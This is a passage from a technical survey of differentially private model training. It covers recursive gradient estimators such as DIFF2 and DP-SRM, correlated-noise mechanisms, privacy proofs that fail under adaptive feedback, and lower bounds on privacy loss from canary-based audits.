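*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) turns such judgements directly into noise levels. It is designed for federated learning, in which clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Each client adds noise only to layers whose weights have a norm above some threshold. Li and colleagues reason that layers with small weights contribute little to the predictions, so an attacker would have difficulty extracting anything useful from them. In the layers that do receive noise, the amount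 depends on how much the client's weights differ from those of the shared model.

Li and colleagues state that the whole system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Under the joint rule, this claim has two problems. First, the noise formula gives every selected layer the full ε, as if the client released no other layer. With 16 equally protected layers, the joint ratio is a quarter of the one the formula assumes. Second, the unselected layers get no noise. A layer with σ_g = 0 makes the sum Σσ_g⁻² infinite and the joint ratio zero, so no finite ε follows, however much noise the client adds elsewhere. The choice of layers and the amount of noise also depend on the client's private data, and that dependence would need its own analysis.

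On CIFAR-10 at a nominal ε of 0.2, LaDP-FL reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for a method that adds noise to the whole model. Part of that gain may come from weaker privacy, so the shared label "ε = 0.2" does not make the comparison fair.

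## Querying only the change since the last step

FO-DP-SGD and SMA-DP-SGD lower a query's sensitivity by multiplying the current clipped sum by β, which weakens the signal as much as it weakens each record's influence. Recursive gradient estimators instead query the data only for how much the gradient has changed between the last two models, then add the noisy answer to the previous gradient estimate. If the model has moved only a little, no record's gradient should have changed much, so the new query needs little noise.

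### The estimator and its sensitivity

Suppose each step uses all N records. The estimate at step t is

$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\nabla f(\theta_t;x_i)-\nabla f(\theta_{t-1};x_i)\big]+z_t ,$$

where f is the loss and zₜ is the noise. Without noise, this changes nothing: if vₜ₋₁ is the exact gradient at θₜ₋₁, then vₜ is the exact gradient at θₜ.

To find the conditional sensitivity, fix the transcript. It determines vₜ₋₁ and both models, so the old estimate cancels between neighbouring datasets, and so do the terms of all the shared records. With the divisor N held constant, adding Alice's record a leaves a difference of

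$$\frac1N\big[\nabla f(\theta_t;a)-\nabla f(\theta_{t-1};a)\big].$$

A loss is smooth with constant λ if moving the model by some distance changes each record's gradient by at most λ times that distance. The sensitivity is then at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|}{N},$$

compared with C/N for an average of clipped gradients. With C = 1, λ = 1 and models 0.05 apart, the sensitivity falls from 1/N to 0.05/N. A twentieth of the noise gives the same privacy. Alternatively, a developer could leave the noise unchanged, and 400 such queries would cost no more than one query for the full gradient, because the squares of μ add up.

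Nobody knows a useful λ for a typical neural network, and some networks have discontinuous gradients. The algorithm can enforce the bound by clipping each record's gradient difference to length C₂‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖, where C₂ is a guess at λ. If the guess is too low, clipping distorts the estimate, but the privacy guarantee still holds. The algorithm has to clip the difference itself, because clipping the two gradients separately at C would guarantee only that they are at most 2C apart, which is worse than the bound of C on a single clipped gradient.

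The distance between the models can be computed from the transcript of earlier outputs, so the algorithm can safely use it to set the noise. If the noise is proportional to the distance, the noise multiplier is the same for every transcript. Ordinary adaptive composition then applies, without the privacy filters needed when privacy parameters are chosen during training.

### Accumulated noise

Each estimate contains all the noise in the one before it. Suppose training takes 100 steps with C = 1, λ = 1 and a total privacy budget of μ = 1, and the model moves by 0.05 at each step. Plain private gradient descent (DP-GD), which queries the full gradient at every step, has μ = 0.1 per step and noise of 10/N per coordinate.

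A recursive method could use half of the squared budget for one full gradient at the start and half for the 99 differences. The first estimate has noise of 1.41/N. Each difference has a noise multiplier of 14.1 but a sensitivity of only 0.05/N, so it adds noise of 0.70/N. By the last step, the total noise has grown to √(2 + 99 × 0.495)/N ≈ 7.14/N.

Restarting with a new full gradient discards the accumulated noise, but more restarts leave less privacy budget for each full gradient. The table lists the noise per coordinate in units of 1/N, with the same even split of the budget wherever the method uses differences.

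| Full gradient every | Just after a restart | Just before the next one | Root mean square over the run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 step (DP-GD) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 steps | 4.47 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| 25 steps | 2.83 | 4.42 | 3.71 |
| 50 steps | 2.00 | 5.29 | 4.00 |
| 100 steps | 1.41 | 7.14 | 5.15 |

In this example, the distance between models is constant. In real training, noise in the estimate makes the steps longer, which raises the sensitivity of the next query, so that query needs more noise.

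### DIFF2

*DIFF2* (Murata and Suzuki, 2023) analysed this trade-off for training in which several clients hold the data and a trusted server coordinates them. Suppose the N records are split equally among the clients. The basic version, DIFF2-GD, runs for R rounds and restarts every T rounds.

1. In a restart round, each client clips its records' gradients at C₁ and sends their average to the server. The server averages these and adds noise of standard deviation σ₁C₁/N per coordinate. This is the new estimate vₜ.
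2. In any other round, each client computes the change in each record's gradient between the last two models, clips it to C₂‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ and sends the average. The server averages these, adds the old estimate, and adds noise of standard deviation σ₂C₂‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖/N.
3. The server moves the model to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ and sends it to the clients.

With T = 1, this is DP-GD.

Murata and Suzuki define neighbours by replacing a record, which doubles both sensitivities, to 2C₁/N and 2C₂‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖/N. If K = R/T is the number of restart rounds, the RDP cost of the run at order α is

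$$\frac{2\alpha K}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{2\alpha(R-K)}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

The distances do not appear, because they cancel between noise and sensitivity.

The step size η has to control the feedback from noise to distance. If the current estimate is v, the model moves by η‖v‖, and the next round adds noise whose expected squared length is d(σ₂C₂η‖v‖/N)², where d is the number of parameters. Leaving aside the true change in the gradient, each round therefore multiplies the expected squared length of the estimate by

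$$1+d\left(\frac{\sigma_2C_2\,\eta}{N}\right)^2 .$$

This growth is at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7 over T rounds if η ≤ N/(σ₂C₂√(dT)). Murata and Suzuki use a step size of this order, or of order 1/λ if that is smaller.

Their error rate follows from a balance between the two sources of noise. Let

$$a=\frac{\sqrt d}{N\varepsilon},$$

and ignore constants and logarithms. The K full gradients share the budget, so the noise in each has a squared length of about a²K. More restarts make this worse. But they also shorten the stretches over which noise accumulates, which permits larger steps, and gradient descent with the largest permitted step brings the squared length of the true gradient down to about a/√K. The two are equal at K = a^(−2/3), where both are a^(4/3). The best earlier bound for losses that need not be convex was a.

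For 10,000 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, a is 0.001. The bound on the squared gradient falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, with about 100 restarts. Doubling the number of records divides the new bound by 2.5 and the old one by 2. But reaching the new bound takes about 10,000 passes over the data, compared with 1,000 for DP-GD.

The rate assumes that every record's loss is smooth and has bounded gradients, and that both clipping limits are high enough never to take effect, but the privacy guarantee requires none of these assumptions.

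Murata and Suzuki tested DIFF2-GD on regression tasks with a network of ten hidden units, using data on California housing, gas turbine emissions and blog posts. They ran 2,000 rounds, tried restart intervals from 6 to 200 rounds, and allocated 80% of the RDP budget to the full gradients. At ε = 3 and ε = 5, DIFF2-GD finished with lower training loss, test loss and gradient length than DP-GD, although it was sometimes slower at first. These problems have few parameters relative to the number of records, the setting in which the theory predicts a gain, so the results provide little evidence about large networks.

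### Forgetting old noise gradually

Instead of restarting, a method can let old estimates fade. Wang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, do this in DP-SRM, which also works with random batches. For each batch it computes two average gradients, gₜ at the current model and gₜ′ at the previous one, and sets

$$v_t=(1-\beta)\,v_{t-1}+\beta g_t+(1-\beta)(g_t-g_t')+z_t .$$

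Noise from earlier steps shrinks by a factor of 1 − β each time. In return, the query again contains some of the full gradient. If C limits each gradient and C_Δ limits each difference, adding one record to a batch of intended size L moves the query by at most

$$\frac{\beta C+(1-\beta)C_\Delta}{L}.$$

Both gradients must come from the same records, which doubles the computation. Reusing stored gradients from the previous batch would save that work, but it would mean carrying gradients without added noise from one step to the next.

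The theoretical version of DP-SRM limits C_Δ through the step size. After each noisy estimate, the algorithm chooses a step that moves the model no more than a preset distance, so the same noise level works for every step. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues clipped the differences instead. For logistic regression they used C = 1, C_Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, which makes the sensitivity 0.0199/L, about a fiftieth of a plain gradient query's.

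Half of that figure comes from multiplying the gradient by β, which ordinary momentum does too. Averaging noisy DP-SGD gradients with a weight of 0.01 on each new one adds noise of 0.01σ/L per step, compared with 0.0199σ/L for DP-SRM. DP-SRM's estimate is about twice as noisy as ordinary momentum's with the same weight on new gradients, but it is less out of date. Ordinary momentum averages gradients from roughly the last 100 models, whereas DP-SRM uses gradient differences to update its old estimate for the current model.

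FO-DP-SGD and SMA-DP-SGD lack this correction, since their queries are equivalent to those of DP-SGD with more noise. Subtracting the old estimate in a recursive method leaves a direct measurement of how the gradient changed. The difference between two successive full-batch DP-GD releases also estimates that change, but with noise of √2σC/N. In the example with models 0.05 apart, the direct query has noise of 0.05σ/N, about 28 times less. As β approaches zero, the query contains only the change, and what it can reveal about each record shrinks with the distance between the models.

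On MNIST, DP-SRM lowered the test error of a small convolutional network from 5.33% with DP-SGD to 4.49% at ε = 1.2, and from 3.81% to 3.62% at ε = 3, averaged over 30 runs. On CIFAR-10, with convolutional layers pre-trained on public images, the errors were almost equal at ε = 4 (31.0% and 31.2%). DP-SRM took 6,800 steps and 643 seconds, compared with 13,000 steps and 1,115 seconds for DP-SGD, even though DP-SRM computes two gradients per record.

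### Other assumptions, other rates

*Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM* (Tran and Cutkosky, 2022) controls the distance between models by giving every step the same length η, regardless of the estimate's length. The method processes one record at a time, so consecutive steps use different records, whose gradients do not cancel. It therefore compares each record's gradient with the same record's gradient one pass earlier. A pass has N steps, so the two models are at most ηN apart.

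The method's privacy guarantee does not require random sampling. It adds up the differences using tree noise, so the accumulated noise grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Instead of clipping, Tran and Cutkosky set the noise from known limits on the gradient and its rate of change, so the privacy proof fails if the loss exceeds either limit. They acknowledge that their bookkeeping is slow, with a total running time that grows like N^(11/3).

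Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and Thakurta (2024), in *Optimal Rates for O(1)-Smooth DP-SCO...*, study convex losses and a single pass over the data. Their algorithm, Accelerated-DP-SRGD, combines the recursion with Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum that speeds up gradient descent. It queries

$$(t+1)\,g_t-t\,g_t'=(t+1)(g_t-g_t')+g_t' ,$$

adds up these queries and divides the sum by t + 1. The result is the DP-SRM recursion with β = 1/(t + 1), so the weight of the fresh gradient falls as training proceeds. The models must also move less and less for the first term to stay small. If the best model without constraints lies inside the permitted region, the true gradient shrinks as training approaches it, and so do the steps. Otherwise the algorithm has to move more slowly.

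The aim is to use as few sequential steps as possible, which matters when each step requires communication with many devices. For a million records, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about 1,000 steps with batches of 1,000. If the best unconstrained model lies inside the constraint region, about 32 steps with batches of 32,000 are enough. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that without acceleration, the sampling error accumulated late in the run would be as large as with batches of one record, whatever the actual batch size. The accuracy guarantee requires convexity, but the privacy guarantee holds without it if the algorithm clips the gradients and their differences.

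The table compares the guarantees for the earlier example of 10,000 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1. It lists gradient lengths, which are the square roots of the squared lengths used for DIFF2. All figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds scale and do not predict real performance.

| Method | What the bound limits | Bound | Value | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
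| DP-GD | Gradient length | a^(1/2) | 0.032 | 10⁸ |
| DIFF2-GD | Gradient length | a^(2/3) | 0.010 | 10⁹ |
| DP-SRM | Gradient length | a^(2/3) | 0.010 | 10⁶ |
| Momentum aggregation | Gradient length | a^(2/3) + N^(−1/2) | 0.013 | 10⁹ |
| Accelerated-DP-SRGD | Excess loss on new data (convex only) | a + N^(−1/2) | 0.004 | 2 × 10⁵ |

The three methods for nonconvex losses reach essentially the same accuracy. DP-SRM needs by far the least computation because it reads small random batches and never needs a full gradient. The version of DP-SRM that Tran and Cutkosky described in 2022 still had the same rate as DP-GD, and the better rate came later.

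### Recursion without a central server

*Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction* (Fan, Luo and Zhang, 2026) applies the DP-SRM recursion to nodes that exchange models only with their neighbours in a network. Its method, PRDO, combines the recursion with Exact Diffusion, an existing technique that corrects the bias that arises when nodes hold different kinds of data. Each node builds its estimate from noisy queries, and an observer who sees all the messages can reconstruct every node's past models and estimates. The sensitivity bound for DP-SRM therefore applies unchanged.

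Fan and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten nodes in a ring, each holding 4,500 images with a different mix of classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PRDO | 53.37 | 54.28 | 54.42 |
| Exact Diffusion | 52.96 | 54.08 | 54.19 |
| Exact Diffusion with momentum | 53.07 | 53.95 | 54.22 |
| Momentum tracking | 53.02 | 53.97 | 54.22 |
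| Decentralized DP-SGD | 47.83 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

Fan and colleagues attribute PRDO's lead to both the recursion, which reduces errors from noise, and Exact Diffusion, which corrects the disagreement between nodes. Exact Diffusion appears to matter far more, since on its own it gains more than five percentage points over decentralized DP-SGD in the table. The closest control for the recursion is Exact Diffusion with momentum, which also gives old gradients a weight of 95% but does not use differences. PRDO beats it by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Each figure is an average over five late checkpoints, which does not show how much the results would vary between runs. PRDO also computes two gradients per record, while the others compute one.

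These settings also limit the recursion to a small benefit. With C = 1, C_Δ = 0.001 and β = 0.05, PRDO's sensitivity is 0.051/L, about a twentieth of that of Exact Diffusion. But 0.050/L of this comes from the factor β, and momentum alone reduces the noise in the same proportion. The differences add only 0.001/L to the sensitivity, but they can add little to the estimate either. Even if every difference reached its limit and pointed the same way, their sum would have length 0.019, while the gradients can contribute up to 1.

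A limit of 0.001 probably also cuts off most of the real change in a record's gradient. At ε = 4, in a network with 100,000 parameters, privacy noise alone would move the average of the ten models by about 0.02 per round. The gradient would have to change by less than 5% of that distance to stay within the limit. The convergence theorem assumes that clipping never takes effect, so it probably does not cover this experiment.

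A test without privacy noise supports the recursion more clearly. Fan and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on 32 nodes with batches of 16 records, using five sets of random batches. Late in training, PRDO reached smaller gradients than the other methods. With full gradients, PRDO and Exact Diffusion followed exactly the same path, as expected from the theory, so PRDO's gain with batches came from reducing sampling noise.

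## Correlated noise, and privacy proofs that fail under feedback

Correlated-noise training reuses earlier noise draws. At each step, the algorithm adds a fresh draw and subtracts part of earlier ones, so less noise builds up in the model. The observer never sees these draws, unlike the old noisy estimates that recursive estimators such as DP-SRM reuse.

### What a fixed transcript leaves open

Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, study the simplest case, in which each step cancels part of the previous draw only:

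$$o_t=s_t+z_t-\lambda z_{t-1}.$$

Here sₜ is the clipped sum, the z are independent Gaussian draws, and λ is the share of the previous draw that the algorithm cancels. The first step has no previous draw to cancel. This λ is unrelated to the smoothness constant λ of the recursive estimators.

Suppose Alice's record enters only the first batch, where it adds a vector v of length C. For a fixed first release o₁, the first noise draw must have been o₁ − s₁ without her record and o₁ − s₁ − v with it, where s₁ is the clipped sum of the other records. The algorithm subtracts λ times this draw from the second release, so her record shifts that release by λv, even though the second batch does not contain it. By the same reasoning, it shifts the third release by λ²v, and so on.

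The step-by-step method used for queries that contain old outputs therefore fails. Counting a sensitivity of C for the first step and zero for the rest misses the later shifts. Taking the worst case over all records at every step is safe but overestimates the privacy loss, because it treats a record used once as if it had entered every batch. Getting a tight bound requires tracking one record through the whole sequence.

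### Noise on a weighted history of gradients

Anyone who has the releases can compute yₜ = oₜ + λyₜ₋₁, starting from y₁ = o₁. The old noise then cancels completely:

$$y_t=s_t+\lambda s_{t-1}+\lambda^2s_{t-2}+\dots+z_t .$$

Because oₜ = yₜ − λyₜ₋₁, each list can be computed from the other. Releasing clipped sums with partly cancelling noise is therefore exactly as private as releasing a weighted history of clipped sums with independent noise.

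With the models held fixed, a record used once shifts the list of y by v, λv, λ²v and so on. The squared lengths add up, so the sensitivity of the whole list is at most

$$C\sqrt{1+\lambda^2+\lambda^4+\dots}=\frac{C}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}} .$$

For λ = 0.5 this is 1.155C. The draws therefore need a standard deviation of 1.155σC to give the same guarantee, μ = 1/σ, as independent noise of σC.

In return, the total noise in the model falls. With a constant learning rate, the model depends on the sum of the releases, and the noise in that sum after n steps is

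$$z_n+(1-\lambda)(z_1+\dots+z_{n-1}) .$$

The table shows both effects for 1,000 steps with each record used once. All rows have μ = 1/σ.

| Cancellation | Sensitivity, in units of C | Noise in one late release, in units of σC | Noise in the sum of all releases, in units of σC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (DP-SGD) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 18.3 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.29 | 3.09 | 7.6 |
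| λ = 0.97 | 4.11 | 5.73 | 5.7 |
| λ = 1 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 31.6 |
| Parts of all earlier draws | 1.81 | 2.04 | 3.3 |

Cancelling the whole previous noise draw gives no improvement over DP-SGD, because the sensitivity grows as fast as the accumulated noise shrinks. The best λ for the final sum is about 0.97.

The method in the last row of the table is one of a family called matrix mechanisms. If the clipped sums are the rows of a matrix S and the noise draws are the rows of Z, these mechanisms release S + W⁻¹Z for some public matrix W. Multiplying by W gives WS + Z, whose rows are weighted sums of the clipped sums so far, plus independent noise. For a record used once, the sensitivity is C times the length of W's longest column. The weights in a column are 1, λ, λ², … in DP-λCGD, and 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, … in the last row's method.

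Choquette-Choo, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, proved that this kind of cancellation improves the trained model, not just the running sums. In mean estimation with learning rate η, privacy noise adds error proportional to η under DP-SGD, but only to η² log²(1/η) under the best correlated noise. In linear regression, the largest gains come in directions where the gradient is weak, since gradient descent is slow to undo old noise there. For very long runs, they make the cancellation fade with age, because otherwise the sensitivity grows without limit.

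Large deployments already use such methods. In *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators* (2022), Denisov, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Stack Overflow posts in a single pass of 2,048 rounds. With optimized noise correlations, a falling learning rate and larger batches, their model at ε = 18.9 closed more than two thirds of the accuracy gap between the previous best private model and a non-private one.

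Most matrix mechanisms have to store earlier noise draws, each as large as the model. DP-λCGD stores only the random number generator's state and regenerates the previous draw from it, so the state is as sensitive as the noise itself. Kalinin and colleagues found that this added less than 2% to the running time for their larger models, while keeping the noise in the computer's main memory added up to 78%. They acknowledge that using standard generators, which are not cryptographically secure, may weaken the privacy protection.

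They also found that the λ with the least accumulated noise did not give the best accuracy. The best value of 1/(1 − λ) was typically two to four times smaller than the noise calculation suggested, even after the calculation allowed for random batches. For example, if the calculation gave λ = 0.97, the best λ would be roughly 0.88 to 0.94. One likely reason is the noise in individual releases, which at λ = 0.97 is almost six times that of DP-SGD.

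### Records used in several epochs

In plain DP-SGD with known batches, a record used k times has a total sensitivity of √k C, however far apart the uses are. With correlated noise, the spacing matters. If Alice's record is used again before the effect of its first use has faded from the weighted history, the shifts from the two uses overlap. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction have a combined squared length of 4 if they overlap and 2 if they don't.

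Kalinin and colleagues therefore assume that a record enters at most k batches, at least b steps apart. If the weights in W depend only on age, are never negative and never increase with age, the worst case is a record that enters at steps 1, 1 + b, 1 + 2b and so on, and contributes the same vector of length C each time. The sensitivity is then C times the length of the sum of the columns of W for those steps.

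The next table applies this rule to ten epochs. The first row has 390 batches per epoch, about what CIFAR-10 gives with batches of 128. In the second row, every step uses the whole dataset. Each pair of columns compares independent noise to correlated noise with λ = 0.5, again at μ = 1/σ for the whole run.

| Batches per epoch | Sensitivity / C, independent | Sensitivity / C, λ = 0.5 | Noise in the sum / σC, independent | Noise in the sum / σC, λ = 0.5 |
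|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 390 | 3.16 | 3.65 | 197 | 114 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5.77 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

With 390 steps between uses, the shifts hardly overlap, so the sensitivity is √10 × 1.155C. But with full batches they overlap at every step, and the extra noise this requires outweighs the cancellation. Kalinin and colleagues prove that λ = 0 is the best choice in their family for full batches. In their experiments, the best λ also fell as batches grew, but rose with the number of epochs when the batch size was fixed.

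These figures depend on what removing a record means. Kalinin and colleagues substitute an empty record, so every other record keeps its place in the sequence. Under the replacement convention of Pillutla and colleagues, the sensitivity for a record used once at λ = 0.5 is 2.31C instead of 1.155C.

Random batches are harder to account for here than in plain DP-SGD because one draw can affect many later releases, as in DiceSGD. Conditional composition is one way to handle this. Kalinin and colleagues instead assign each record at random to one of the batches in an epoch, reuse that assignment in every epoch, and estimate the resulting privacy loss by simulation.

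### Why feedback does no harm with Gaussian noise

These sensitivity calculations all treat the models as fixed. In training, each model depends on earlier releases, so a privacy proof for gradients fixed in advance does not automatically apply, even if the dataset never changes.

Denisov and colleagues proved that for matrix mechanisms with Gaussian noise, the guarantee is the same in both cases. Write the output as B(WS + Z). The theorem has three conditions:

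- The entries of Z are independent Gaussian draws with the same standard deviation ν.
- B and W are fixed matrices, and their product is invertible and lower triangular. Each output then needs only the clipped sums computed so far.
- For any two sequences S and S′ that neighbouring datasets could produce with the models held fixed, the length of W(S − S′), taken over all its entries, is at most κ.

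If the mechanism is μ-GDP for sequences fixed in advance, it is also μ-GDP when each gradient depends on earlier outputs, with μ = κ/ν in both cases. The same holds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Pillutla and colleagues state a version for any series of queries with Gaussian noise, provided that a single bound on the series' combined sensitivity holds for every possible sequence of models. Both versions cover records used in several epochs, because the bound can include all of a record's uses.

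The proof is simplest when W itself is lower triangular, as in DP-λCGD. For a fixed transcript, each entry of the weighted history is then Gaussian with the same variance under both datasets, and only its mean differs. The direction of the shift and its size at any one step may depend on the transcript, but the squared shifts never sum to more than κ². Smith and Thakurta's composition theorem for Gaussian steps covers this case.

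If W is not lower triangular, the early entries of WS depend on gradients that do not exist yet. Take two steps and

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=W^{-1}=W .$$

The first entry of WS is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which depends on s₂ before training has reached the second step. But the actual output is S + WZ, and W only rotates and reflects the noise. This doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian draws of equal variance, so the mechanism is equivalent to DP-SGD with independent noise. Denisov and colleagues show that a suitable rotation makes any permitted W lower triangular without changing the distribution of the outputs, which reduces the general case to the lower triangular one.

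### Noise with a quiet direction

The rotation argument applies only to Gaussian noise. Denisov and colleagues construct a two-step mechanism that is private for fixed inputs but not when the second input depends on the first output.

The first input is always zero, so the first output is just the first noise draw and reveals that draw's direction. The second draw has standard deviation σ in every direction except that one, where its standard deviation is much smaller. The second draw is Gaussian given the first, but the two are not jointly Gaussian.

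Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and the noise in the quiet direction has standard deviation 0.05σ. Two candidate inputs of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. If an attacker has to choose the inputs before seeing the first output, their difference typically has a component of only about 0.02 along the quiet direction. That is 0.4/σ standard deviations of the quiet noise, much less than the 2/σ in the other directions. An attacker who sees the first output can choose inputs whose difference lies entirely along the quiet direction, where it is 40/σ standard deviations.

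Such a failure requires δ > 0. Under pure differential privacy, the ratio of the probabilities under the two datasets has the same bound for every possible list of outputs and inputs. The attacker uses the same rule to choose inputs from outputs under both datasets, so the rule cancels from the ratio. With δ > 0, the ratio may exceed the bound for rare outputs, and an attacker who can react to outputs may make them common.

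### A failure with fresh noise in every round

Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* that a privacy proof can fail under feedback even when every round uses fresh, independent randomness, so avoiding noise shared by the two steps is not enough on its own.

They study training on a stream of users, where removing one user moves everyone after them up a place. Their method collects arrivals into bins of random size, so that one extra user changes at most two neighbouring bins, and passes the bins to an existing mechanism for noisy running sums. They therefore needed to know when a mechanism's privacy proof for fixed inputs still holds when later inputs depend on earlier outputs.

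Their counterexample has two rounds, each with one input bit and one output bit. The probability of the second output depends on both inputs:

| First input | First output is 1 | Second output is 1, if second input is 0 | Second output is 1, if second input is 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

With ε = 0, δ must be at least the largest difference in any event's probability between neighbouring inputs. This largest difference equals the sum of the differences over all pairs of outputs that are more likely under one input than under the other. For the two streams that differ in the first input, the sums split by the first output as follows.

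| First output | Contribution if the second input is 0 | Contribution if the second input is 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0231 | 0.0040 |
| 1 | 0.0669 | 0.0760 |
| Total | 0.0900 | 0.0800 |

Changing the second input instead gives 0.08 or 0.09. The mechanism is therefore (0, 0.09)-private for every stream fixed in advance.

Now suppose the attacker sees the first output before choosing the second input, which is the same under both datasets. The better choice is 0 after an output of 0 and 1 after an output of 1. Adding the larger entry from each row gives 0.0231 + 0.0760 = 0.0991, so the claimed δ of 0.09 is too small.

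The excess here is only about 10%, but it is enough to refute the general claim. The error comes from analyzing both rounds together while assuming the attacker cannot react, which gives a δ of 0.09. Ordinary adaptive composition adds the separate worst cases, 0.03 for the first round and 0.09 for the second, and gives a valid δ of 0.12. The counterexample to exact privacy filters also relies on the attacker's ability to react.

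### The stable-context condition

In the counterexample, the second input is common to both datasets, yet it changes how much the second output reveals about the first input. Chan and colleagues rule this out with a stable-context condition. It has two parts:

1. Each round uses fresh randomness, independent of all other rounds, and depends only on the inputs so far.
2. If two input histories differ in one place, how well an attacker can tell them apart from the current output depends only on the round and on the difference itself. Inputs that are the same in both histories may change the output, but not the privacy cost of the difference.

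They prove that a mechanism that meets this condition keeps its fixed-input guarantee under feedback. Before the changed input, the outputs have the same distribution with or without the change. After it, the distribution of the evidence each round adds does not depend on the history, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing later inputs based on earlier outputs.

An earlier version of the paper required only the first part. The counterexample satisfies that part, so Chan and colleagues added the second. The mechanisms they use for running sums meet the stronger condition, so the correction did not rule out any of those applications.

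In DP-λCGD, the releases oₜ fail the first part of the test because consecutive steps share a noise draw. The equivalent list yₜ passes both parts, because each entry has a fresh draw and Alice's record causes the same shift whatever the other clipped sums are. The releases are post-processing of that list. A gate that switches a memory on or off according to the current clipped sum fails the second part, because whether Alice's gradient can flip it depends on other people's gradients.

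The theorem covers only histories that differ in one place, so a record used ten times requires group privacy, which multiplies ε by ten. The Gaussian theorem covers all ten uses at once, and μ grows only by a factor of √10 if the uses are far apart.

A mechanism that fails the test may still be private. The theorem does not cover the random binning step in Chan and colleagues' method, so they give a separate proof for it that accounts for feedback. They also advise such a proof for optimizers that feed extra state, such as momentum or adaptive scales, into the private sum.

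## What attacks measure, and what the final model alone reveals

A privacy proof gives an upper bound on the privacy loss, but several of the proofs discussed so far have gaps. A privacy audit gives a lower bound. The auditor attacks the training algorithm and calculates the smallest privacy loss that could explain the attack's success. Audits also provide evidence about how much less an observer learns from seeing only the finished model, which the transcript assumption leaves open.

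### From error rates to a lower bound

The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, called a canary. They train many models with the canary and many without it, then try to tell from each output whether the canary was there. Let TPR be the share of models with the canary that they identify correctly, and FPR the share of models without it that they mistake for the first kind. The definition of differential privacy, applied to the outputs on which the auditor answers "canary", requires TPR ≤ e^ε FPR + δ. Hence

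$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

Both rates are estimates, so the auditor uses the lower confidence limit for TPR and the upper one for FPR. Otherwise, a single lucky detection with no false alarms would give an infinite lower bound on ε. The number of models also limits how large an ε the auditor can establish. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) calculated that with 1,000 trials even a perfect attack establishes only ε ≥ 5.60.

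A lower bound above the claimed ε refutes the claim, up to the chosen confidence level, because the guarantee covers every dataset, every record and every attack. A lower bound below the claimed ε can mean that the proof is loose or that the attack is weak. Earlier audits of MST and AIM, two widely used generators of synthetic tables, reported ε = 0. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, traced this to badly chosen decision thresholds. With a better threshold, they measured μ ≈ 0.43, close to the 0.45 that the accounting implies.

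A developer can deliberately lower the privacy loss that audits measure. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) filter out records that appear to be outliers under the partly trained private model. The proven ε stays the same, but standard audits then measure almost no privacy loss. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the true loss is smaller than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of it.

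The formula above can also understate the loss when the attack is as good as possible. A Gaussian release with μ = 0.27 satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 23%, the best possible attack detects 32% of the canaries, which gives only ε ≥ 0.33. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, therefore compare the error rates with the Gaussian trade-off curve:

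$$\mu\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{TPR}).$$

In the example this recovers μ = 0.27. In one of their tests, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate, while the first formula needed 100 million. The error rates can refute a claim of μ-GDP for any algorithm, but converting the measured μ into an ε at a tiny δ is valid only if the algorithm's trade-off curve is Gaussian or close to it.

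### A sensitivity error found by audit

Backpropagation Clipping is a training method that limits each layer's input to length C₁ and its backpropagated error signal to length C₂, so one record's gradient in that layer has length at most C₁C₂. The method's published code reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled digit. They guessed that a model had been trained on the digit whenever its loss on that digit was below a threshold, which they had chosen using separate models. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for sampling error, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so ε was above 2.79.

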